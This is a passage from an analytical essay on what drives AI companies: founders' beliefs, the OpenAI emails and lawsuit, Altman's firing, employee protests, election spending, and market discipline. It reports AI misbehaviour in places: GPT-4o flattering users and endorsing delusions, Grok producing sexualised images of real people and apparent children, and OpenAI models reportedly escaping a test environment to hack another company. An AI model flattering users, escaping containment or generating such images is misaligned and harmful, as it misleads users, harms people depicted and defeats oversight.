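The best survey of founders is older and covers the whole technology industry. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed about 600 founders and company leaders found through Crunchbase, a database of start-ups. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018) compares their answers with those of voters and campaign donors. Most of the founders were Democrats. They supported income redistribution, free trade and liberal social policies, but opposed regulating business, a combination that is rare among other rich Americans.

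Broockman and his co-authors think this comes partly from values that technology founders tend to share to begin with, not just from their wealth. If so, a change in founders' financial interests might not change their minds.

Founders' dislike of regulation is the survey finding that matters most for AI, and the public doesn't share it. But the survey predates ChatGPT by more than five years and included very few people who now run frontier labs. Since then, several famous technology investors and founders have backed Trump, while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is asking Congress for more regulation.

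### Accelerate, build carefully, or doubt

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has backed several AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies.

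Andreessen's argument about lives is serious, because AI that cured diseases a year earlier would save a great many people. But a delay might also save lives. If a year's delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average. That is more than the roughly 60 million people who die each year from all causes, so it would outweigh even an AI that arrived a year earlier and prevented every death. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether there is a danger that delay would reduce. Andreessen thinks there isn't, and has called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", on the grounds that AI is not alive and wants nothing. That reply doesn't cover people who use AI to kill, or a system that pursues a badly chosen goal without wanting anything in the human sense.

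Many people at Anthropic think AI is dangerous and build it anyway. The company wrote in January 2026, in the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier". Amodei adds that he would stop if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This position assumes that others would build the technology anyway, that Anthropic is more careful than they are, and that its presence doesn't speed them up much. Someone could accept the first two assumptions and still reject the conclusion because they doubt the third.

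Other lab leaders seem to reason in a similar way. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a Turkish report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, says that senior people in the labs see themselves as the good side and believe that stopping would make things worse. Irving objects that companies exaggerate how hard it is to coordinate, and that each of them could stop without the others.

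Sceptics doubt that general AI is close, or that the idea is useful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adapt slowly. On this view, a country or company gains much less from racing to build the strongest model than its leaders imagine. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers thought general AI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3% thought it already existed.

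Some people who doubt today's methods are still building AI. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that would try a different approach.

### Does one ideology drive the pursuit of general AI?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that these outlooks have more in common than their holders admit. TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these movements aim to enhance humans or merge them with machines. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the distant future.

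Gebru and Torres trace this family of ideas to twentieth-century eugenics, which shared its hope of producing superior beings and its habit of ranking people by intelligence. They argue that no scientific or engineering problem required anyone to aim for AGI. Believers chose that goal because they expected it to bring utopia, or disaster if the wrong people got there first, and both expectations justify spending enormous sums. Gebru and Torres object that a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose to test it against, so nobody can show that it is safe. They prefer AI built for a specific task.

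There is good evidence that these movements helped start the labs. DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference on the "singularity", a hypothetical point when technology begins to improve itself beyond human control. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

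Yudkowsky is also a problem for the theory, because he now thinks that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. The bundle can include both him and Andreessen, so we can't use it to predict whether a company will speed up or stop. The writer Ozy Brennan similarly objected in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that the acronym lumps together movements with different aims. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that it overlooked a long left-wing tradition of hopeful thinking about technology. Tracing an idea to a bad source also doesn't make it false, and whether AI could escape human control doesn't depend on what the first people to worry about it believed.

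Kohout, a former AI researcher, argues in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026) that such ideologies help explain the industry's contradictions. That seems right about people who warn of extinction while building the technology. But the theory explains the present less well than it explains the years around 2010 to 2015, when few investors expected to make money from AGI. Google, Alibaba and Nvidia don't need an ideology to invest in a product whose sales are growing this fast. If every believer had resigned in 2026, the labs would probably have hired replacements and carried on.

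### What founders wrote in private

Founders write essays to persuade people, so documents they expected to stay private are a useful check. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and both sides published old emails to support their case.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit that would own the technology on the world's behalf and pay its researchers as a start-up would. Rivalry, conviction and money were therefore part of the plan before the company existed. But Altman was also trying to recruit Musk, who was known to distrust Google's AI work, so even this email was an attempt to persuade.

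OpenAI's public announcement that December promised open research, free from the need to make a profit. Within weeks, Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for a while "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". At least some of the founders therefore saw openness partly as a way to attract staff.

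By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised how much computing they would need, and they discussed creating a for-profit company, arguing mainly over who would control it. Musk proposed taking a majority stake or folding OpenAI into Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the others refused. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk by email that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it.

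In 2017 Brockman asked himself in his diary what would take him to a billion dollars. The diary is better evidence of his motives than an email because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone. The entry makes it harder to believe that the founders turned to profit only because computing was expensive, the reason OpenAI's lawyers gave in court, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). However, OpenAI accused Musk of quoting the diary selectively, and wanting to be rich is compatible with wanting AI to benefit everyone.

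The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit company dismantled, and up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Musk said he would appeal. The jury never decided whether the founders had broken their promises to him or misused his donations, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The emails are still useful evidence of what the founders were thinking, but the verdict did not settle which side had described them fairly.

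Fewer of Anthropic's private documents have become public. In 2023 TechCrunch obtained a presentation in which the company told investors that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Amodei explained to staff why Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states, although doing so might enrich dictators. He wrote that ensuring no bad person ever benefited from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money.

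Amodei's November 2026 essay gives more space to other motives, such as his wish to treat diseases that had affected his family. He also insists that the "Race to the Top" doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. The investor presentation sounds much more like a race, but companies raising money tend to promise that they will win. Since Amodei thinks a lab influences others most when it leads, Anthropic wants to lead in both the private and public accounts. They give different reasons for wanting the lead, but a company that wanted both influence and money could honestly have written all of them.

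## Can founders, employees and funders change what gets built?

Private emails and survey answers show what founders and researchers wanted, but not whether they could get it. Cases in which their preferences conflicted with commercial or competitive pressure are better evidence.

### Leaving to start a safer rival

Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI until late 2020, when he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic. All seven founders had been leaders at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Amodei said in a 2024 interview that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not why he left, though people often assumed it was. He thought arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to build a company others would want to copy.

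Investors who cared about AI safety helped to create Anthropic, but they could not afford to keep it at the frontier. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on AI risk, led a $124 million investment in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose foundation funded similar research before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, led a $580 million investment in 2022. In September 2023 Amazon promised up to $4 billion, almost six times as much as those two rounds together.

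There is some evidence that other companies copied Anthropic, since eleven later adopted frameworks similar to its scaling policy. Its research may have spread too. In December 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Two years later OpenAI described training its models to reason about written safety rules before answering. The methods are similar, but OpenAI could have developed its own independently. Some of Anthropic's research might also have happened without the split from OpenAI. Chris Olah, who leads its work on understanding what happens inside models, had led similar work at OpenAI.

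The split also gave OpenAI a strong competitor. Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released a similar one that April. OpenAI had sold code-writing models since 2021 and would probably have built such a tool anyway, but Anthropic's success gave it a reason to hurry. Anthropic therefore probably sped up the development of agents that work with little supervision, which are among the systems it worries about most.

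Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI as an alternative to Google. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started Thinking Machines. Each founder could change how one company worked, but also added another company that needed money, computing power and researchers.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

Some founders tried to protect their aims by giving a board the power to overrule investors. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms of the sale required an independent ethics board to supervise DeepMind's work on general AI, according to ProMarket (2024). Google never said who sat on that board. OpenAI's nonprofit board had clearer powers, and used them on 17 November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

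OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's president, Altman received a text from a co-founder on Thursday night and learned by noon on Friday that he had been fired (Axios, *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president*, 2023). The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned.

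Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 730 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board reinstated the two men (Catacora, 2023, *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI*). Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

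The staff had money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the firing put the sale in doubt. After Altman returned, The Information reported that the sale was back on track, with investors led by Thrive Capital planning to buy up to $1 billion of stock. If employees had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each. In another sale a year later, each current employee could sell up to $10 million of shares, according to Fortune (2024).

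Employees may have had motives other than money. Many liked Altman, and the board never fully explained to them why it had dismissed him. Microsoft had also offered to match their pay, so they could leave without losing much, and that offer may have mattered more than the share sale. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman and even to let the company close, but Microsoft could have hired the people who knew how to build the models and given them the same computers.

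It is less clear that the board was trying to make AI development safer. At the 2026 trial, Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever, who had also voted to remove him, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. CBS News reported that he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in 2024 that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the firing. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

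The episode is therefore strong evidence that a board cannot easily remove a popular chief executive whose staff can get jobs elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that commercial pressure overrides safety concerns, because the directors never asked the staff to choose between commercial goals and safety.

### Google's staff and the Pentagon

In 2018 Google's management wanted to keep its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones, but employees opposed it. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). On 1 June an executive told staff that Google would not renew the contract. A week later the company published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

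The letter had warned that the work could damage Google's brand and its "ability to compete for talent", as quoted in Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. Few people know how to build advanced models, and much of what they know is not written down, so a company that loses a team can lose months of progress. Its rivals may gain those months if they hire the team. Suppose losing thirty researchers would delay a model by two months, and each month of delay costs the company $200 million. Management should then give up a contract worth less than $400 million to keep them, if it believes they would really leave. Maven was reportedly worth at most $15 million to Google at first, so the employees were asking the company to give up relatively little money.

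That October Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, but it lacked some of the required certifications, so it may not have expected to win.

The Intercept (2018) reported that Google finished its existing work on Maven and did not rule out other military contracts. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, and in 2024 it gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software. Google's employees changed which company built the system, and perhaps how soon the military got it.

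Google employees failed to stop a military deal in 2026 similar to the one staff had opposed in 2018. When news leaked that Google would let the military use its Gemini models in classified networks for "any lawful purpose", nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter. About a thousand eventually signed, but Google went ahead. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why staff had less influence than in 2018. Google had closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had made jobs less secure, and some managers expected AI to replace engineers.

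Refusing had also become riskier for Google, because several competitors had accepted similar terms and the government had just punished Anthropic for rejecting them. If Google had given in to its staff, it might have lost far more than one contract. Employees who objected also had fewer places to go, since Anthropic was the only leading American lab that had refused.

OpenAI's staff had somewhat more success. After the company signed its own Pentagon agreement, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Customers and employees both objected, so it is hard to tell how much influence each had.

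### Resignations and warnings

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI more capable than people. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the following May. Fortune (2024) reported Leike's remark that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", along with the exits of other safety and policy staff. Fortune later reported that the team, which OpenAI disbanded, never got the promised computing. Leike joined Anthropic, as did the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman that August, according to Palazzolo, Victor and Efrati in *Trio of OpenAI Leaders Depart, Take Leave of Absence*.

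These departures probably moved safety expertise from one lab to another without slowing either lab. A researcher who resigns in protest loses any influence over the employer's decisions, and the colleagues who stay are likely to be less worried. OpenAI may have become less cautious because its most cautious people left.

Warnings have sometimes had clearer effects. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back the shares of departing employees who refused to sign agreements not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Within days Altman apologised, and the company released former staff from the agreements. Current and former employees of several labs then published a letter asking for a right to warn the public, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI included protection for employees who report serious dangers. Employees gained more freedom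 to speak, which is easier for a company to grant than a change to its products.

Employees also put pressure on Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation of AI, and the group expected another $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the group had become such a distraction. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses leaked messages to describe the revolt, in which some employees warned that colleagues might leave for Anthropic. Some staff also said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival group. Leading the Future still had plenty of money, including $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

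### The letter of July 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number soon passed 1,200. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

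The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought so many people could sign it because they only had to agree that the world should be able to slow AI development if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the signatories disagreed about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could easily do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new governance tools would not become excessive.

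The letter was very different from the Maven petition. Its signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so it was partly a message from management to the government. It asked no company to give anything up, and it described each one as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote in a comment quoted by The Indian Express that companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down". These are the views of people who know the industry well, but they also excuse the signatories for not slowing down.

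Any effect of the letter is hard to separate from that of OpenAI's disclosure, a week earlier, that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of pacing and Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). In an interview published the same day, Altman suggested that development might have to slow and linked this to the hacking incident. Amodei used the letter's phrase in the title of his September essay. The letter may have made it easier for executives to ask for limits in public, but the government has not proposed any. In September, the United States and China agreed to talks, which are the closest thing to the effort the letter requested, but there is no sign that the letter caused them.

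### Money in the 2026 elections

AI executives and investors also tried to choose who would write the rules. In the November 2026 congressional elections, two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the two networks' spending and results.

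| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen's firm, the Brockmans and other technology investors | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | Spent $8 million against him, and he lost | Spent $15 million for him |

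Leading the Future won more often largely because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in competitive races most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency groups went to losers. The AI groups' largest general-election bet, on a Republican senator in South Carolina, failed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First also lost its most expensive contest, even though it spent almost twice as much as its opponents. It had backed Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, in a Democratic primary.

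Voters may have mattered more than either group. By election day, two-thirds of them thought AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed part of their success to opposition to data centres. Before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the groups were changing tactics because both parties' supporters disliked the industry.

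Winning candidates may also disappoint their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. However, a group that wants to prevent regulation needs support from fewer politicians than one that wants to pass it, because a bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and the president can still veto it.

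Individual donors spent much more than either network. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts the contributions of Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mostly to Republicans, and Musk's spending in Texas alone at about $224 million. Most of the statewide candidates Musk backed there lost.

Technology investors have had more direct influence inside the government. In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, a former executive at Scale AI, became the president's science adviser. Sacks and Kratsios were two of the three officials who signed the AI Action Plan that July. Sacks also argued for selling some American chips to China, and Trump later allowed such sales. But before he appointed any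 of these men, Trump had already promised to repeal his predecessor's AI order. Nvidia was also lobbying for the chip sales. The investors probably affected the details of the policy more than its general direction.

### Are the willing all that remain?

If leaders who refuse to race lose money, staff and influence, those left in charge will be people willing to race. Competition would then explain their preferences, and replacing them would change little. Dafoe made a similar argument about societies that decline powerful technologies, but the argument can be tested more directly on companies and their leaders.

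Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the method behind today's language models, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped to build. He started a chatbot company, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back. Google had lost one of its best researchers by being cautious, so scarce talent can push a company to go faster as well as to be more careful. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive lost their seats, and many of the people most worried about safety later left. Much larger commercial investors also replaced funders who cared about safety.

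Selection is a poor explanation for other changes, because many of the same people were there before and after. Altman co-founded OpenAI when it promised open, nonprofit research, and he was in charge when it dropped its cap on investors' profits. Anthropic's seven founders were still there when it gave up its promise to pause. These people adapted to pressure or changed their minds. If they adapted to pressure, relieving it might change their conduct again without anyone being replaced.

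Anthropic is also a problem for the simplest version of the argument. It refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and lost the contract, yet its revenue kept growing quickly. It held back Mythos for months and remained at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI, which received the best grades in the December 2025 safety index, were also among the most successful companies at selling AI. Their sales may have funded their safety work, but they clearly didn't need to be careless to succeed.

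A defender of the selection argument could reply that Anthropic has refused particular customers and release dates, but has never refused to build frontier models. This seems right. No company has stayed at the frontier while declining to train stronger models, because competitors overtake any company that stops. Selection therefore strongly affects whether a leading company builds advanced AI, but has much less effect on how carefully it does so, which customers it serves and when it releases its models.

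### When a few people decide

The opposite view is that leaders have unusual influence in AI because there are so few frontier labs. A bakery competing with fifty others has to charge about what they do, and it will close if its costs are much higher. A lab with four or five serious rivals, billions in cash and customers who can't easily replace it has more freedom to choose. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s chapter *Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave their boards unusually wide discretion, partly to resist pressure for profit.

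Control within the companies is concentrated too. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and the founders' special share gives them most of the votes at Anthropic. In 2023 Zuckerberg decided to publish the weights of Meta's Llama 2 model and let most companies use it commercially, while OpenAI and Google sold access to their models. Once the weights were public, he could not take them back. Meta earns its money from advertising and gains when AI becomes cheaper, so the decision also served its commercial interests. But another chief executive with the same interests could have chosen differently.

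The best evidence for this view is that leaders facing similar pressure have made different decisions. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, while Altman and Google's leaders accepted versions of them. Each cared enough about the decision to accept lost business or angry employees. But the military still got its models, because only one supplier refused. A leader can reliably change what his own company does, but to change what the field does, he has to control something rivals can't supply, as a company with a long lead would, or persuade them to make the same choice.

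## When do markets punish harmful AI, and when do they fail to?

Outsiders can restrain an AI company by making harmful conduct unprofitable, which economists call market discipline. Customers can leave, and businesses that build products on its models can switch suppliers. Investors can sell their shares. Insurers can charge it more or refuse to cover it, and courts can order it to compensate the people it hurt.

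Market discipline should work best when a harm is visible, falls on the buyer and comes from a product that is easy to replace. This fits the evidence that competition improved care in English hospitals but made New York's garages more lenient. Courts can protect people who aren't customers, but a judgment is worth little if the company can't pay it.

### Who pays for safety when one company builds on another's model

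Many people use AI through a business that has put a lab's model into its own product. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much the lab and the business would each spend on safety if they cared only about profit.

In the model, one provider sells access to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot cuts their costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider loses nothing directly. Something similar happened to Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the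 airline to pay him about C$812.

The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm then decides how much extra training to pay for, and the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost of serving one customer is a + b/N^β, where N is the total amount of safety training. The cost that remains however much training the model gets is a, the size of the avoidable accident costs is b, and β describes how quickly training prevents accidents. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the avoidable costs.

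Each firm adds training examples until the next one would cost more than the profit it adds. If each example costs λ, and a firm gains profit A when its cost per customer falls by one unit, the firm stops at N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)) examples.

Competition affects the result through A. A travel agency that cuts its accident costs by $1 a booking saves that amount on every booking it already had, and it can also lower its price and take customers from other agencies. If every agency did the same, none would take customers from the others, and travellers would get much of the saving through lower prices. Agencies that agreed on safety spending to maximise their joint profit would therefore spend less than competing agencies. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a firm acting alone gains 3.7 times as much from a cost reduction as the reduction adds to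 joint profit. If β is 1, each firm wants 1.9 times as much training as would be best for the five together.

Tsoy finds that competing firms spend more on safety than a cartel would, but this doesn't mean that each new rival makes products safer. A new rival takes some of every firm's sales, so preventing accidents saves each firm less. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers the amount of training each firm wants by about 20%.

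The provider's incentive is worse, because it profits from safety only by charging the firms more for a safer model, and the firms bargain to keep part of the gain. Suppose the provider gets half of the gain and must do four times as much training to double the benefit to the firms. Tsoy's formulas then imply that it does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the whole industry, as long as the firms also do some of their own. If it charges by use instead of by subscription, it does only about an eighth in the five-firm example, because a charge on each use raises the firms' costs and makes them less competitive, so they resist it more.

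The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more training, because it could train the model once for all of them. But each firm bargains separately and would rather let the others pay. Firms that do their own training make up the shortfall, so the final product is no less safe, but each of them pays for similar work.

A law that moved part of the existing liability from the firms using an AI model to its provider would change only the price of access, because the provider would pass on the cost. New liability would raise safety spending if training could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost would shrink the business and give everyone less reason to invest.

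Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers small, frequent errors that cost firms money and become rarer at a predictable rate as training increases. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes, and most of the victims would not be customers. The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. That is reasonable when the training keeps a chatbot from inventing refund rules, but not when it makes an agent pause to ask permission.

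Businesses sometimes refuse a product they consider unsafe. In May 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. Several large banks had restricted it earlier that year. These companies could see the risk, and their own secrets were at stake. That August OpenAI launched a version for businesses and promised not to train its models on their data.

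### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it praise almost anything. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the updated model had even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

Users' ratings had helped cause the problem. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers by combining several signals, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this signal and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up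 data "risky".

Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it relied on the users' reaction and released the version. Complaints spread over the weekend, and on Sunday night the company changed the model's instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the old version. It later promised to block future releases for behaviour like this, even if users seemed happy.

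Customers therefore helped to cause the fault and then got it fixed within days, probably because they were judging different things each time. Someone rating a single answer in private likes to hear that his idea is brilliant, but he can tell that something is wrong when he sees a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a stranger's dangerous plan. The people who objected mostly complained rather than stopped using ChatGPT. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company reported 800 million that October.

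In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which gave flattering answers less than 6% of the time in the company's own tests, down from 14.5%. Many users found the new model cold and asked for the old one back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The restored model was not the April version, and some users had missed GPT-4o's writing style rather than its praise. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how many people would have chosen it, because users on the free plan couldn't.

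In experiments with 1,604 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) also found a preference for flattering models. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. A company that followed its customers' preferences would make this harm worse, and a rival with a franker model might lose customers.

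### Leaving over a principle

Consumers sometimes punish a company for harm they don't expect to suffer themselves. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on Friday 27 February 2026, hours after the government had cut off Anthropic. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

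Switching was unusually easy. It took a few minutes and cost nothing, and the news had just shown people that a rival had refused similar terms. Customers who boycott a company need an alternative that behaves better, and they rarely get so clear a comparison.

The effect on OpenAI was probably small. The uninstall figure compares one day with another and doesn't measure the total number of users, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription. Organisers of the QuitGPT boycott claimed in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, which was under 0.2% of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at about the same time. The protest may have helped push Altman to renegotiate parts of the agreement, but the Pentagon still got OpenAI's models.

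### What investors react to

On 8 February 2023, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after Reuters pointed out that an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, made a false claim about which telescope took the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. The mistake harmed nobody. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had presented a new search engine based on OpenAI's technology the day before. The fall gave Google a reason to make Bard more accurate, but also to hurry. The shares recovered within months.

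Harm to strangers has bothered investors less. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 6 January, while this was happening, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, above its $15 billion target. Its investors had probably agreed to most of the deal before the scandal, so the fundraising is only modest evidence that they didn't care. xAI restricted the feature over the following days, while several governments opened investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

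The users who made those images got what they wanted, as drivers did from New York's lenient garages. A company that refused such requests would have lost some customers to Grok.

### The attack on Hugging Face

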